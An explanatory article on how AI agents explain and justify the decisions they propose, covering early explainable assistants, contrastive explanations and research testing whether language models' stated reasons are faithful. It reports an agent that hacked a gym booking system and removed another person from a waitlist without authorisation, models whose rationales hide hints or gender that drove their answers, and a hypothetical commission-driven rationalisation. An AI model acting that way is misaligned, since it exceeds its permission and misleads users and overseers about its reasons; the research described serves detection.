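# How AI agents justify and refine the decisions they propose, and what makes their explanations good

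## Agents that propose, assistants that review, and people who decide

An AI agent is a computer program that takes a goal from a person and works towards it in several steps, using tools such as a web browser, a calendar or a payment service. Some agents complete the whole task. Others stop before the step that commits the person, propose a decision with a reason, and wait for approval. For example, a travel program might pick a flight but ask before paying for it, and a coding agent might ask before running a command.

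The user sets a goal. The *proposing agent* gathers facts, compares the options it has found and proposes one, along with a *rationale*, its account of why it proposes that option. A *personal assistant*, an AI system that acts for this one user and knows their preferences, may review the proposal first. It can question the agent, supply a missing fact or suggest a change. The user then approves, edits or rejects the proposal.

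One program can both propose decisions and review them. One reason to separate these roles is that the proposing agent may belong to a company with something to sell. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), people helped design agents that would represent them, for instance in choosing an energy tariff. They liked the idea of a tool that knew their preferences, but doubted agents from energy suppliers. At first, everyone preferred an agent that advised them and acted only with their explicit permission, though some could imagine allowing it more independence as it earned their trust.

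### A cancelled flight

Suppose a user has a meeting at 17:00 and the airline cancels their flight. The proposing agent finds two replacement flights.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | £180 | £260 |
| Departure | 06:40 | 11:15 |
| Route | one connection | direct |
| Chance of missing the meeting | 12% | 2% |

The agent proposes Option A "because it is cheaper".

It is true that A costs less. But the rationale leaves out the connection, the early start and the chance of missing the meeting, and the agent may not know how much any of these matters to this user. *ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a list of capabilities that Meta researchers think an agent should have, describes two ways to resolve this kind of uncertainty. The agent can ask the user, which the paper says it should do whenever uncertainty about the goal, context or constraints could change the outcome.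 Or it can resolve the ambiguity without asking by using what it has learned about the user, which is how the paper defines personalisation. A personal assistant is useful here because it may already know what the proposing agent would otherwise have to ask.

### What a language-model agent produces along the way

Most new agents run on a large language model, a neural network that generates text. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) distinguish chatbots, which exchange information with their users, from agents, which can also change things outside the conversation, such as a booking or a document. The model typically runs in a loop of thinking, acting and observing. It interprets the goal and plans steps, uses a tool such as a flight search, and reads the result. Then it returns to thinking and confirms or revises the plan.

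A run of this loop can leave four records, which people often confuse. The *plan* is the list of steps the agent intends to take, such as searching the day's flights, discarding those that land too late and comparing the rest. The *reasoning trace* is the text the model writes while working, before its answer, and the user may see all, part or none of it. The *action log* lists the tools the agent called and what they returned. The surrounding software can keep this log without relying on the model's own description. The *rationale* is what the agent finally tells the user, which in the flight example is four words long.

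D'Oro and colleagues say agents should expose their "inputs, reasoning, plans and past actions", at a depth that suits oversight. Users want different items from this list at different times. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked people how they would like an AI system to carry out everyday tasks. One respondent wanted a research assistant to give page numbers and a link to the exact place in each document. For cancelling a subscription, the same person wanted no reasoning, only proof that the agent had done it, which an action log would provide.

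The steps an agent proposes matter as well as the result, because a user who states a goal has usually left the means open. According to *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), a study of agent configurations on the code-sharing site GitHub, people who set up an agent for repeated work specify a goal, a procedure and the tools or information it needs. Casual users often give only the goal. The Indian Express reported that an Australian man asked his agent to help him move up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent exploited weaknesses in the gym's software, made reservations weeks before bookings opened and removed a person ahead of him, all without his authorisation. A request for approval would have helped him only if it had described the method, since he would presumably have accepted "I can get you a place in the class".

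### From CALO to language models

Programs that explained their conclusions existed long before language models. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, go back to expert systems such as MYCIN, a medical program that reasoned from rules supplied by specialists. The first explanations from agents were raw reasoning traces that few people other than the system's builders could understand. Rosenfeld and Richardson consider these traces most useful for debugging.

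Agents built on beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI) gave more readable explanations. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on how people act, in which a belief and a desire together move a person to do something, and an intention commits them to a partial plan. In software, these terms are labels for data. Beliefs are the program's stored information about the world, desires are the outcomes it is set to bring about, and intentions are the procedures it has adopted. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes how such an agent explains itself. The agent logs its past states and actions, and when someone asks about an action, an algorithm selects the relevant beliefs and goals. The result resembles the way people explain each other's actions. For example, someone might say that a boy opened the window because he believed someone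 was outside, or because he wanted to see who it was.

The most complete early example of explanation in a personal assistant is ICEE, the component of CALO (Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes) that answered users' questions about what CALO was doing. DARPA, the American defence research agency, funded CALO, and 22 organisations contributed to it. *Explaining Task Processing in Cognitive Assistants That Learn* (McGuinness, Glass and colleagues, 2007) describes ICEE through the running example of an office assistant told to buy a laptop. The assistant has to collect three quotes, get a signature on an approval form and send the order to the purchasing department. The user can ask at any moment why it is doing one of these subtasks. A simple answer names the larger task that the subtask belongs to. ICEE then offers follow-up questions about why the subtask is unfinished, when it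 will end and what sources the assistant used.

Behind each answer lay a fixed procedure. A piece of software called a wrapper queried the part of CALO that ran tasks. It asked which intentions were active, which procedure had led to each, and which conditions had held before that procedure could start. It stored this snapshot in a database, and ICEE built a formal proof from it. The conclusion of the proof was always that the assistant was now carrying out task T, and it rested on three supports:

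- Relevance: T furthers a larger goal that the user already knows and accepts.
- Applicability: the conditions for starting T held when T started.
- Termination: whether some condition for ending T remains unmet.

For the approval form, the proof would show that approval is a step towards buying the laptop, that the three quotes have arrived, and that nobody has signed yet. ICEE then selected the part of the proof that was relevant to the question. The design also called for information about the alternatives at earlier decision points, which a user needs in order to ask why the agent chose A when B was available.

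McGuinness and colleagues interviewed 10 people who had used CALO for about two weeks. Most were wary of results whose reasoning they could not see, and checked them even when they looked sensible. Many also said they needed to know where a result's information came from to decide whether to trust it, and that knowing this would save them most of the checking. This evidence is weak, partly because the users came from SRI International, where some of the system's developers worked, and knew beforehand that the interview would be about trust. They also reported what would make them trust CALO more, which does not show whether explanations would have helped them notice its mistakes.

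CALO's explainer had an advantage that language-model agents lack, because it drew its answers from the same stored procedures and conditions that drove the assistant's behaviour. Relying on stored procedures also made CALO rigid, since it could only carry out those that people had written or that it had learned. A language model accepts almost any request in ordinary words and writes a fluent rationale for whatever it proposes, but it contains no list of intentions that a wrapper could read out. D'Oro and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that performs better may also be less transparent.

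### What people hand over

Use of these systems is growing quickly from a small base. Yang and colleagues studied Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent, over its first months in 2025. Productivity and learning made up 57% of requests to the agent, and shopping made up another 10%. Personal use accounted for 55% of all requests. The study's list of tasks includes both searching for flights and booking them, though travel's share shrank over time. The figures cover only early adopters.

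The tasks are also getting bigger. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for OpenAI, analysed use of Codex, the company's agent for coding and office work. Weekly users increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026. The share of individual users who sent at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. An automated classifier estimated those durations from a small sample of accounts, so the trend is more reliable than the exact values. Users tended to start a session with their largest request and follow it with narrower ones. Yet fewer than 1% of OpenAI's active individual users had used Codex in the previous four weeks, and Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of American adults did not use chatbots at all in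 February 2026.

People seem readiest to delegate travel tasks. Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults with experience of AI, who each rated nine tasks from a pool of 45. On a scale from 0 (the AI should do none of the task) to 4 (all of it), travel scored highest, with a mean of 2.40. Respondents would hand over the entire task in 21.1% of the travel cases. They were asked to imagine a system that could do the job completely, which probably inflated these figures.

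Two surveys that asked separately about searching and buying both found that far fewer people would let AI make the purchase decision than help them search. In a survey of nearly 3,000 travellers by the consultancy Accenture, reported by Customer Experience Dive, almost nine in ten would accept help with planning and finding the best options. Fewer than a third would let an AI system make the final booking decision, and 7% would let it shop and pay on its own. Gartner (2026), another advisory firm, surveyed 322 consumers about purchases outside travel. Depending on the product, up to 31% would let AI narrow their choices, but at most 11% would let it decide a purchase. Asking for approval makes a difference. PPC Land's *Americans warm to AI travel planning but won't hand over the wallet* reports a survey by the security company HUMAN Security in which 43% of Americans were comfortable with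 an AI assistant booking travel if it asked them before paying. All three firms sell to the businesses concerned, and they word their questions differently, so the percentages can't be compared across surveys.

People say they want the last word, but users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic acknowledges that most of those requests are probably for safe, routine commands. We can't tell from the rate alone whether users read the proposals and agreed or simply clicked, but Anthropic treats it as a sign of habit, and on several subscription plans the agent no longer asks each time by default. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier analysis by the company in which experienced users were already approving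 more actions automatically, though they also interrupted the agent more often when something looked wrong.

Booking a replacement flight differs from approving the fortieth routine command of the afternoon. It happens rarely, it costs money, and the user may not be able to undo it. Here the rationale has a real chance of being read, and it matters what is in it. A language model can easily make one sound convincing, but a convincing rationale may still lack any of the following qualities:

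- It is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that determined the proposal.
- It is accurate if it reports truly what the agent searched, compared and did.
- It is useful if it helps the user accept right proposals and reject wrong ones.
- It is checkable if testing it costs the user less than doing the work again.
- It respects the user's judgement if, where several options are defensible, it leaves the weighing to them.

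## Explanation, justification and rationalisation

An agent that proposes Option B, the direct flight, might say it chose B because it gives the user the best chance of reaching the meeting. This statement is an *explanation* if it describes what actually led the agent to propose B. It is a *justification* if it gives reasons why B is a good choice, whether or not those reasons led to the proposal. Ideally it is both. If something else led to the proposal but the agent presents the justification as an explanation, the statement is a *rationalisation*. The wording can be the same in all three cases, so the user can't tell which it is from the statement alone.

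Philosophers similarly distinguish the reasons that favour an act from the reasons for which someone does it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes *normative* reasons as those that favour or justify an action in the eyes of a well-informed, impartial observer. *Motivating* reasons are those that the person acting takes to favour it, and that guide what she does. An earlier entry in the encyclopedia describes Galahad, who does something pointless because he mistakenly thinks it will serve his indefensible ends. His beliefs and desires explain his behaviour, but nothing justifies it. For a program, the counterpart of a motivating reason is a consideration it used to rank the options, such as price.

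Suppose the agent proposes B, the more expensive but safer flight, because the agent's operator earns more commission on expensive fares. If the user must not miss the meeting, this is a good decision made for a bad reason. Mentioning the commission would explain the decision without justifying it. If the agent instead claimed to have chosen B for its low risk, it would be rationalising, even though the risk is low.

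Suppose the agent chooses B and only afterwards works out the chance of missing the meeting. The argument for B is still sound, so the agent can justify the choice by saying "B leaves you only a 2% risk". But saying "I chose B because of the 2% risk" would be a rationalisation, because the agent didn't know the risk when it chose.

The true cause of a proposal may also give no reason to accept it. If flight B came first in the search results and the agent tends to pick whatever comes first, the order of the list explains the proposal but doesn't justify choosing B. The user would still benefit from knowing this, because they could ask the agent to repeat the search with the flights in a different order.

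### What people ask of an explanation

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews what philosophers and psychologists have found about how people explain things to each other. Its main finding is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another that they expected, and Miller calls the expected alternative the *foil*. For example, if someone asks "Why did Elizabeth open the door?", the answer "because she was hot" works if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if it is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well. Similarly, "because it is cheaper" explains why an agent chose Option A over the more expensive Option B, but not why it chose A over an even cheaper train.

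A contrastive question is often easier to answer, since the answer only has to cover the difference between the two cases. An explanation of why a program labelled a picture as a beetle instead of a spider only needs to mention the six legs. But people often leave the foil unstated. Someone who asks "why this flight?" may be thinking of a later departure, another airline or staying at home, and the agent has to work out which.

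Explanations are also selective. According to Miller, people pick one or two causes out of a sometimes infinite number, and biases affect which they pick. The chapter *Generating Explanations to Justify Choice* describes software that makes choices for its user and calculates which reasons to give. The program adds up the advantages of the rejected option, weighted by how much the user cares about each. It then adds up that option's disadvantages, largest first, until their total exceeds that of the advantages, and mentions only the disadvantages it has counted.

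For example, suppose the program has chosen B. For this user, the lower price counts 0.20 in A's favour, while the risk of missing the meeting counts 0.30 against A, the connection 0.10 and the early start 0.05. The risk alone outweighs the saving, so the program gives only the risk as its reason for rejecting A. This explanation is short, but it comes from the same comparison the program used to choose B.

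This link is weaker in some cases. The program also imitates human habits, such as avoiding extreme options, and these can lead it to choose an option that does not have the best weighted sum. Its explanation is then that the chosen option has a better relationship between cost and benefit. This is closer to a justification, because it leaves out the habit that changed the choice.

Miller also found that causes satisfy people more than statistics do. "There is a 12% chance of missing the meeting" becomes a better explanation when the agent adds that a delay to the first flight could make the user miss the connection. But a user deciding whether to spend another £80 needs the probability as well as the cause.

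Finally, explanations are social, so a good explainer fits them to what the listener already believes. *Providing personalized Explanations* (Luo, Studer and Dastani, 2023) formally defines when an explanation succeeds. It treats an explanation as a set of linked claims, such as A, therefore B, therefore C. The listener needs their own grounds for accepting A and each step. Where they have none, the model inserts a variable as a placeholder. The listener understands the explanation exactly when no variables remain.

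Suppose the agent argues that the connection is short, so a small delay would make the user miss it and possibly the meeting. If the user has no grounds for believing that the connection is short, their feedback reveals the gap and the agent explains further. Luo and colleagues prove that this conversation ends with the listener able to justify the original claim, as long as the explainer knows of some explanation that the listener can understand. The proof covers only understanding, so a user could follow every step of an argument that had nothing to do with how the agent chose.

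### Answers from beliefs, desires and valuings

Agents built on beliefs, desires and intentions can derive contrastive answers from the same structure that controls their behaviour. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, shows how, using the example of an agent that fetches coffee. Its program is a tree with the goal of getting coffee at the top and three ways of reaching it below:

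- Kitchen coffee is free but poor, and requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's.
- Coffee from Ann's office is free and decent, but Ann has to be in.
- Coffee from the shop is good but costs money.

Suppose Ann is out, and the agent takes its own card and gets coffee from the kitchen. When someone asks why the agent took its own card, the software searches the tree for the relevant desires and beliefs, and for *valuings*, which are preferences between options that were open. The full answer has six items. One is the desire to get kitchen coffee. Three are beliefs that made the action possible or ruled out an alternative: the agent's own card was available, a staff card was available, and Ann was not in her office. The other two are valuings: the agent prefers its own card to a colleague's, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

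If the person instead asks why the agent took its own card rather than a colleague's, the software finds where the two actions diverge in the tree and drops everything that applies equally to both. The remaining two items are that the agent's own card was available and that the agent ranks it above a colleague's. If the person doesn't name an alternative, the software works out an answer for every action that could have replaced this one and combines the answers. In a test on 1,000 randomly generated trees, contrastive answers stayed about the same length once the full answers exceeded ten items.

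Winikoff then tested both types of answer in an online study. He received 161 responses and kept 104 after removing people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent trust ratings. The remaining participants read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones and a third saw none. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive versions of each explanation.

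Participants preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two, with no clear preference in the others. The group that read contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than the group that read full ones, by roughly half a point on a five-point scale. But neither group reported significantly more trust than people who saw no explanation. In two scenarios, those who read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than those who read none.

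One of the less popular contrastive answers shows why the foil matters. The robot flipped a pancake with a spatula and explained, "I did this because I have a spatula." This would satisfy someone who wondered why it hadn't tossed the pancake in the air, but Winikoff suggests that readers may not have been thinking of that alternative. In the full explanation, the robot also said that the first side was ready. Both systems behaved sensibly throughout, so the study doesn't show whether contrastive answers would help anyone notice a mistake.

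People seem to want to hear about valuings most. In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) asked people to imagine that a phone assistant had bought them a bus ticket home, although they usually walked or cycled, and to rank five explanations. The odds of preferring an explanation were about 11 times higher if it included a valuing, in this case that the bus was quickest and that the assistant believed speed mattered most to the user. Mentioning beliefs, such as that no bicycle was available, roughly doubled the odds. The study used a single imagined scenario, but including valuings also lets users, who know best what they care about, correct the assistant if it is wrong about their priorities.

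### Answers from rules

An agent can also justify its decisions by citing the rules it follows. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated robot that goes shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot can afford only one. One rule forbids it to leave the store with anything it hasn't bought, and another requires it to leave with everything the person wants. The rule against stealing has priority, so no number of extra items can make up for a theft.

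We can score each plan by the number of items stolen and the number missing, and compare plans on the first number, using the second only to break ties. Buying only the glasses scores (0, 1), which is better than buying the watch and stealing the glasses, which scores (1, 0). When someone asks why the robot didn't leave with everything, the software constructs a plan in which the robot does and compares the violations in the two plans. The robot answers that leaving with unpaid glasses is worse than leaving without the watch. If no plan could have achieved what the person asks about, the robot says so.

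When someone asks why the robot bought the glasses, however, it replies that it could have avoided buying them without breaking a more important rule. Buying only the watch would also have scored (0, 1). Something in the software settled the tie, but none of the rules favoured buying the glasses, and the robot doesn't invent a reason.

The software constructs the alternative plan only after someone asks, so in one sense the argument comes after the choice. It is still an explanation, because the software rejects the alternative using the same ranking that it used to select the robot's actual plan. Kasenberg and colleagues assume that the robot has found the best plan under its rules and that nothing happens by chance. The answer also justifies the plan only as well as the rules themselves can be justified. Like Galahad, a robot with bad rules could explain its behaviour accurately but not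 justify it.

In a preliminary evaluation, 89 people each read one of three versions of dialogues with the robot. Those who read the detailed answers reported a better understanding of its decisions than those who read vague summaries or literal translations of the logic. They also trusted the robot more than readers of the literal translations did, but the difference in trust between them and readers of the vague summaries was not statistically significant. The study relied on people's own reports of their understanding and did not ask them to predict what the robot would do next.

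### Is a good justification enough?

Without a goal tree or a ranking of rules to draw on, a language-model agent can still write a good justification, and someone might argue that the user needs nothing more:

1. The user wants a good decision.
2. A sound justification shows that the decision is good.
3. Therefore it doesn't matter where the justification came from.

This argument has some merit. Nobody rejects a mathematical proof because its author found it by luck. Miller allows that, when the aim is to build trust, convincing someone that a decision is correct could sometimes matter more than telling them its true cause. He acknowledges that the explainer and the listener then have different goals, since the listener wants to understand the decision.

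The problem with the second premise is that the agent chooses which reasons to present. It may say only true things about a flight and still leave out the decisive drawback. Flights differ in price, timing, comfort and risk, so even a bad one nearly always has some advantage. Suppose a user thinks a proposal has a 50% chance of being right, and the agent can find an attractive argument for 95% of right proposals and 90% of wrong ones. After hearing such an argument, the user should raise that estimate only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. These figures are only an illustration, but agents can argue for an option that someone else has picked, and researchers have run a trial in which agents argue for options assigned at random.

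A defender can reply that a justification with a decisive omission isn't sound, because a sound one would cover every serious alternative and every consideration that matters to the user. This preserves the premise, but to judge a justification sound, the user would have to know that nothing important was missing. Unless they repeat the search, they must rely partly on how the agent selected its reasons, so the origin of the justification matters again.

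Another problem with the conclusion is that the user also needs to predict the agent's next decision. Miller cites the psychologist Fritz Heider's view that people look for explanations to build a stable picture of someone or something, which they can use for prediction and control. A user who hears that the agent chose B to protect the meeting will expect it to protect the next meeting too. If commission drove the choice, the agent may propose an expensive flight with a tight connection next time, so the explanation can mislead the user about future decisions even though the justification for B was sound.

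The best reply is that users don't need to predict the agent's decisions if each proposal comes with a complete justification that they can check when it arrives. Knowing that the order of a list drove the last decision would also help little if the next list comes in an unknown order. This reply works for a single decision that the user examines in full, but not for someone who lets the agent act alone because its past reasons sounded right, or who approves its proposals out of habit.

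### How people explain their own choices

Human advisers don't always know why they chose something either. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports a study in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. When they explained their choice, nobody mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied that it had affected them. Position played the same part here as the order of the flights.

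Nisbett and Wilson think that people often answer such questions by asking themselves what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs. Another of their studies supports this. Students read an extract from a novel, with or without a passage describing a baby's dirty crib. The passage did not detectably change the extract's emotional impact, yet 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students whose version lacked the passage predicted that it would have much the same effect, so those who had read it seemed to know no more about its influence than those who hadn't.

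The stockings study has weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson point out themselves. People may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Another factor may have mattered more to their choice than position, in which case they were right to mention it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with its psychological causes. On this view, a shopper might correctly report that she compared the stockings and that her motivating reason for choosing a pair was that it seemed the best made, without knowing that its position made it seem so.

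The choice-blindness experiments, which Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues began publishing in 2005, are harder to explain in this way. Participants looked at two photographs of faces and chose the more attractive one. In some trials the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed over the rejected one and asked why the participant had chosen it. Most didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Some of these reasons could have applied to either face, but some participants cited a detail that only the rejected face had, such as earrings, which can't have been why they chose the other face.

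We can ask more of an agent than of a person because an agent is easier to test. A shopper can't make the same choice for the first time twice, but an experimenter can restart an agent from the same point with the flights in a different order, and see whether it proposes a different flight without mentioning the order in its explanation.

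## Faithfulness: whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A rationale is faithful to the extent that it reflects what actually determined the agent's proposal. Faithfulness is separate from plausibility, which is how convincing the rationale is to a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that researchers often confuse the two. "Because it is cheaper" is a plausible reason for proposing Option A even if price played no part in the choice. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge mistakes it for the actual reasoning behind a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

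Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. Suppose the agent misreads the search results and proposes A because "it is direct". The reason is false and the proposal may be bad, but the rationale is faithful because the agent did propose A for that reason. Conversely, a rationalisation is unfaithful even if it gives a true reason for a good proposal.

Jacovi and Goldberg advise against testing faithfulness by comparing a model's explanation with an expert's, because the expert's explanation shows what the decision should have been based on, not what it was based on. They also advise against asking people whether an explanation looks faithful, since anyone who could tell would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

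An explanation can help people make better decisions and still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights the words that supposedly led to its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People would trust the answers with highlighted words and doubt those with highlighted punctuation, so they would make better decisions with the program than without it. But the highlighting would never show what had influenced the answer.

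Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to judge faithfulness by degree rather than as all or nothing, because an explanation simplifies the process it describes and a critic can always find some case where the two differ. They suggest asking how faithful a model's explanations are for a particular task or type of input. An agent's rationales might be reliable for comparing two flights, for example, but not for planning a week's holiday.

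A language model has no goal tree to compare with its rationale, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They change something and check whether the decision and the rationale change together.

### Planting an influence

Suppose an experimenter gives the agent the same two flights in both orders and gets these results:

| First in the list | Proposal | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | "Price: it is £80 cheaper" |
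| B | B | "Price: £260 is good value for a direct flight" |

The prices are the same in both runs, so they can't explain why the proposal changed. If the order caused the change, both rationales omit the real reason.

One pair of runs isn't enough to show that the order affects the choice, because a language model can give different answers to the same request. If the experimenter repeats each order 50 times, and the agent proposes A in 45 runs when A comes first but in only 15 when B comes first, the order clearly matters. Price could matter too, for example if the agent looks at prices but judges the first one it reads more leniently. The test therefore shows that the rationale omits an influence, but it doesn't show that the stated reason had no effect.

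*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits Miles Turpin and colleagues with introducing this type of test for language models in 2023. They added cues to the models' instructions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that the cues changed the models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried six types of hint on reasoning models, which write a long trace before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

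Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. According to one hint, a Stanford professor favoured this option. According to two others, the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, or someone had found it through unauthorised access to the answer key. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the suggested option. This happened 10,276 times with the five hints that added text to the question. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each trace acknowledged relying on the hint.

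Overall, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of traces, though the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% between models. The rate also varied by hint. It was 79.4% for the stolen answer key, 53.9% for the professor's opinion and 35.5% for the model's supposed earlier answer. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers's study of DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. We can therefore infer little about how often a model acknowledges one type of influence from a high rate for another.

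These percentages depend heavily on the judge. When Young used a search for key phrases, followed by a panel of three models for unclear cases, the overall rate rose to 82.6%. For the professor hint, it rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. The search counted any mention of the professor's opinion, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the answer depended on it. The search would therefore count a trace containing "the professor suggests C, but let me check", even if the trace then gave other reasons for choosing C.

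The user may never see the trace, so it also matters whether the final answer mentions the hint. Using a rougher keyword search, Young found the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it in 93% of its traces and none of its answers. Young describes this gap as suppression, but it may also arise because final answers are brief and leave out most of what is in the trace.

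Young's sixth hint is the closest to the flight example. It only reordered the options so that the target came first. It caused only 186 switches in nearly 6,000 attempts, and Young left it out of the comparison between hints, partly because there was no added text to search for in the traces. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often a model's explanation would mention that it picked an option because it was listed first.

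Planting an influence reveals only influences that the experimenter thinks of. Some of the changed answers may also be due to chance, since Young ran each version of a question only once. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out that these tests produce fewer cases to examine as models get better at ignoring misleading cues. Yet a model that ignores a professor's opinion may still omit the real reasons for its answer. The models Young tested followed the hints in about 20 to 45% of cases on average, so they are still some way from this limit.

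### Changing one fact

An experimenter can also change a fact already in the question instead of adding a cue. In one example from *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job, a man of 54 and a woman of 26. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. Matton and colleagues then swapped the applicants' genders and left everything else the same. The model now chose the 54-year-old, who had become the woman, 70% of the time. Gender had therefore affected its choice, but its explanations cited age, skills and character, and never gender.

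To turn this into a score, Matton and colleagues first measure how far the model's answers shift when one fact changes. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Before the swap, the model chose the 54-year-old 26% of the time and the 26-year-old 74% of the time. Afterwards, the figures were 70% and 30%. A direct calculation gives gender an effect of

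0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.74) ≈ 0.42

They then measure how often the explanations cite the fact as a reason, which for gender is 0%. After doing this for every fact in a question, they calculate the correlation between the size of each fact's effect and how often it is cited. A score of 1 means that the two rise together. A score below 0 means that the explanations tend to cite facts with smaller effects more often.

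Three models answered 30 questions designed to invite social stereotyping and 30 from medical licensing exams, giving 50 answers to each version of a question. On the stereotyping questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On the medical questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. The samples were small and the scores very uncertain (GPT-4o's 0.56 could plausibly be anything from 0.24 to 0.86), so the ranking means little. Newer models have since replaced all three.

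One question in Matton and colleagues' study described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asked who was generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined, giving the reason that the men's actions were ambiguous. When the researchers removed the men's incomes, the model often chose the man who had asked for help. The actions were just as ambiguous as before, so ambiguity can't have been the whole reason for refusing to choose. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training had made the model cautious about social groups, and that its explanation left this out.

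An experimenter could use this method on the travel agent by raising the price of A or moving its departure to 10:00. Some facts are hard to change separately, though. Removing the connection would also reduce the chance of missing the meeting, so the experimenter couldn't tell from a new proposal which of the two had mattered. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when facts are linked like this.

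The test can also miss reasons that are each sufficient on their own. Suppose the agent rejects A because of the connection and the early start, and either would have been enough. If the experimenter removes only one, the agent still rejects A because of the other. The experimenter would then conclude that neither fact mattered and mark down a rationale that truthfully mentioned both.

### Altering the reasoning trace

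An experimenter can also edit the model's reasoning trace and have the model continue from there. Young describes a 2023 study by Tamera Lanham and colleagues, who cut short the traces of Claude models, inserted mistakes into them and paraphrased them. If the model's answer follows an inserted mistake, the answer depends on the trace. If the answer stays the same whatever the trace says, the model may have reached it another way. Lanham and colleagues found that this dependence varied substantially between tasks.

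In the flight example, the experimenter could change "A costs £180" to "A costs £380" partway through the trace. If the agent still proposes A "because it is cheaper", the price comparison in the trace probably didn't determine its choice. But the agent might instead have gone back to the search results and corrected the figure, which is what we would want.

A trace can also pass this test while leaving out the original cause. For example, an agent might begin its trace with the merits of a flight because that flight is first in the list, and then propose the flight because of those merits. Changing the merits in the trace would change the proposal, so the trace does affect the answer, but it never mentions the order of the list.

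### Predicting the agent's other decisions

A rationale that describes how the agent decides should help an observer predict what the agent will do in similar cases, a property called *simulatability*. Suppose the observer knows that the agent chose A at £180 over B at £260, and has to predict its choice if B cost £200. The proposal alone gives little basis for a prediction, but if the agent said it chose A "because it is cheaper", the observer should predict A again. The experimenter then gives the agent the new prices to check the prediction.

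Mayne and colleagues measure how much explanations improve such predictions with the *normalised simulatability gain*:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose observers predict 70% of an agent's decisions correctly without its rationales and 79% with them. The gain is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so the rationales provide 30% of the possible improvement. If the observers had started at 85%, the same nine-point increase would have given a gain of 0.09 / 0.15 = 0.60. A gain of 1 means perfect predictions with the rationales, and a negative gain means the rationales made predictions worse.

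The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on seven datasets from health, business and ethics. A model might read a short description of a patient, decide whether the patient had heart disease and explain why. Five other models, acting as observers, saw the description and the decision and predicted what the first model would decide about a second, similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. The similar cases came from the same datasets, which avoided the strange cases that invented edits can produce. Outside the ethics questions, they differed from the original in at most two details. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of cases, for a total of 7,000.

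Explanations helped observers predict the behaviour of all 18 models, with gains of between 11% and 37%. The smallest Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models gave the least informative explanations, but size and gain were not clearly related among the proprietary models. For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues also gave observers the reasoning traces instead of the explanations meant for users. The traces, which were about five times as long, helped less, possibly because the important reasons were harder to find in them.

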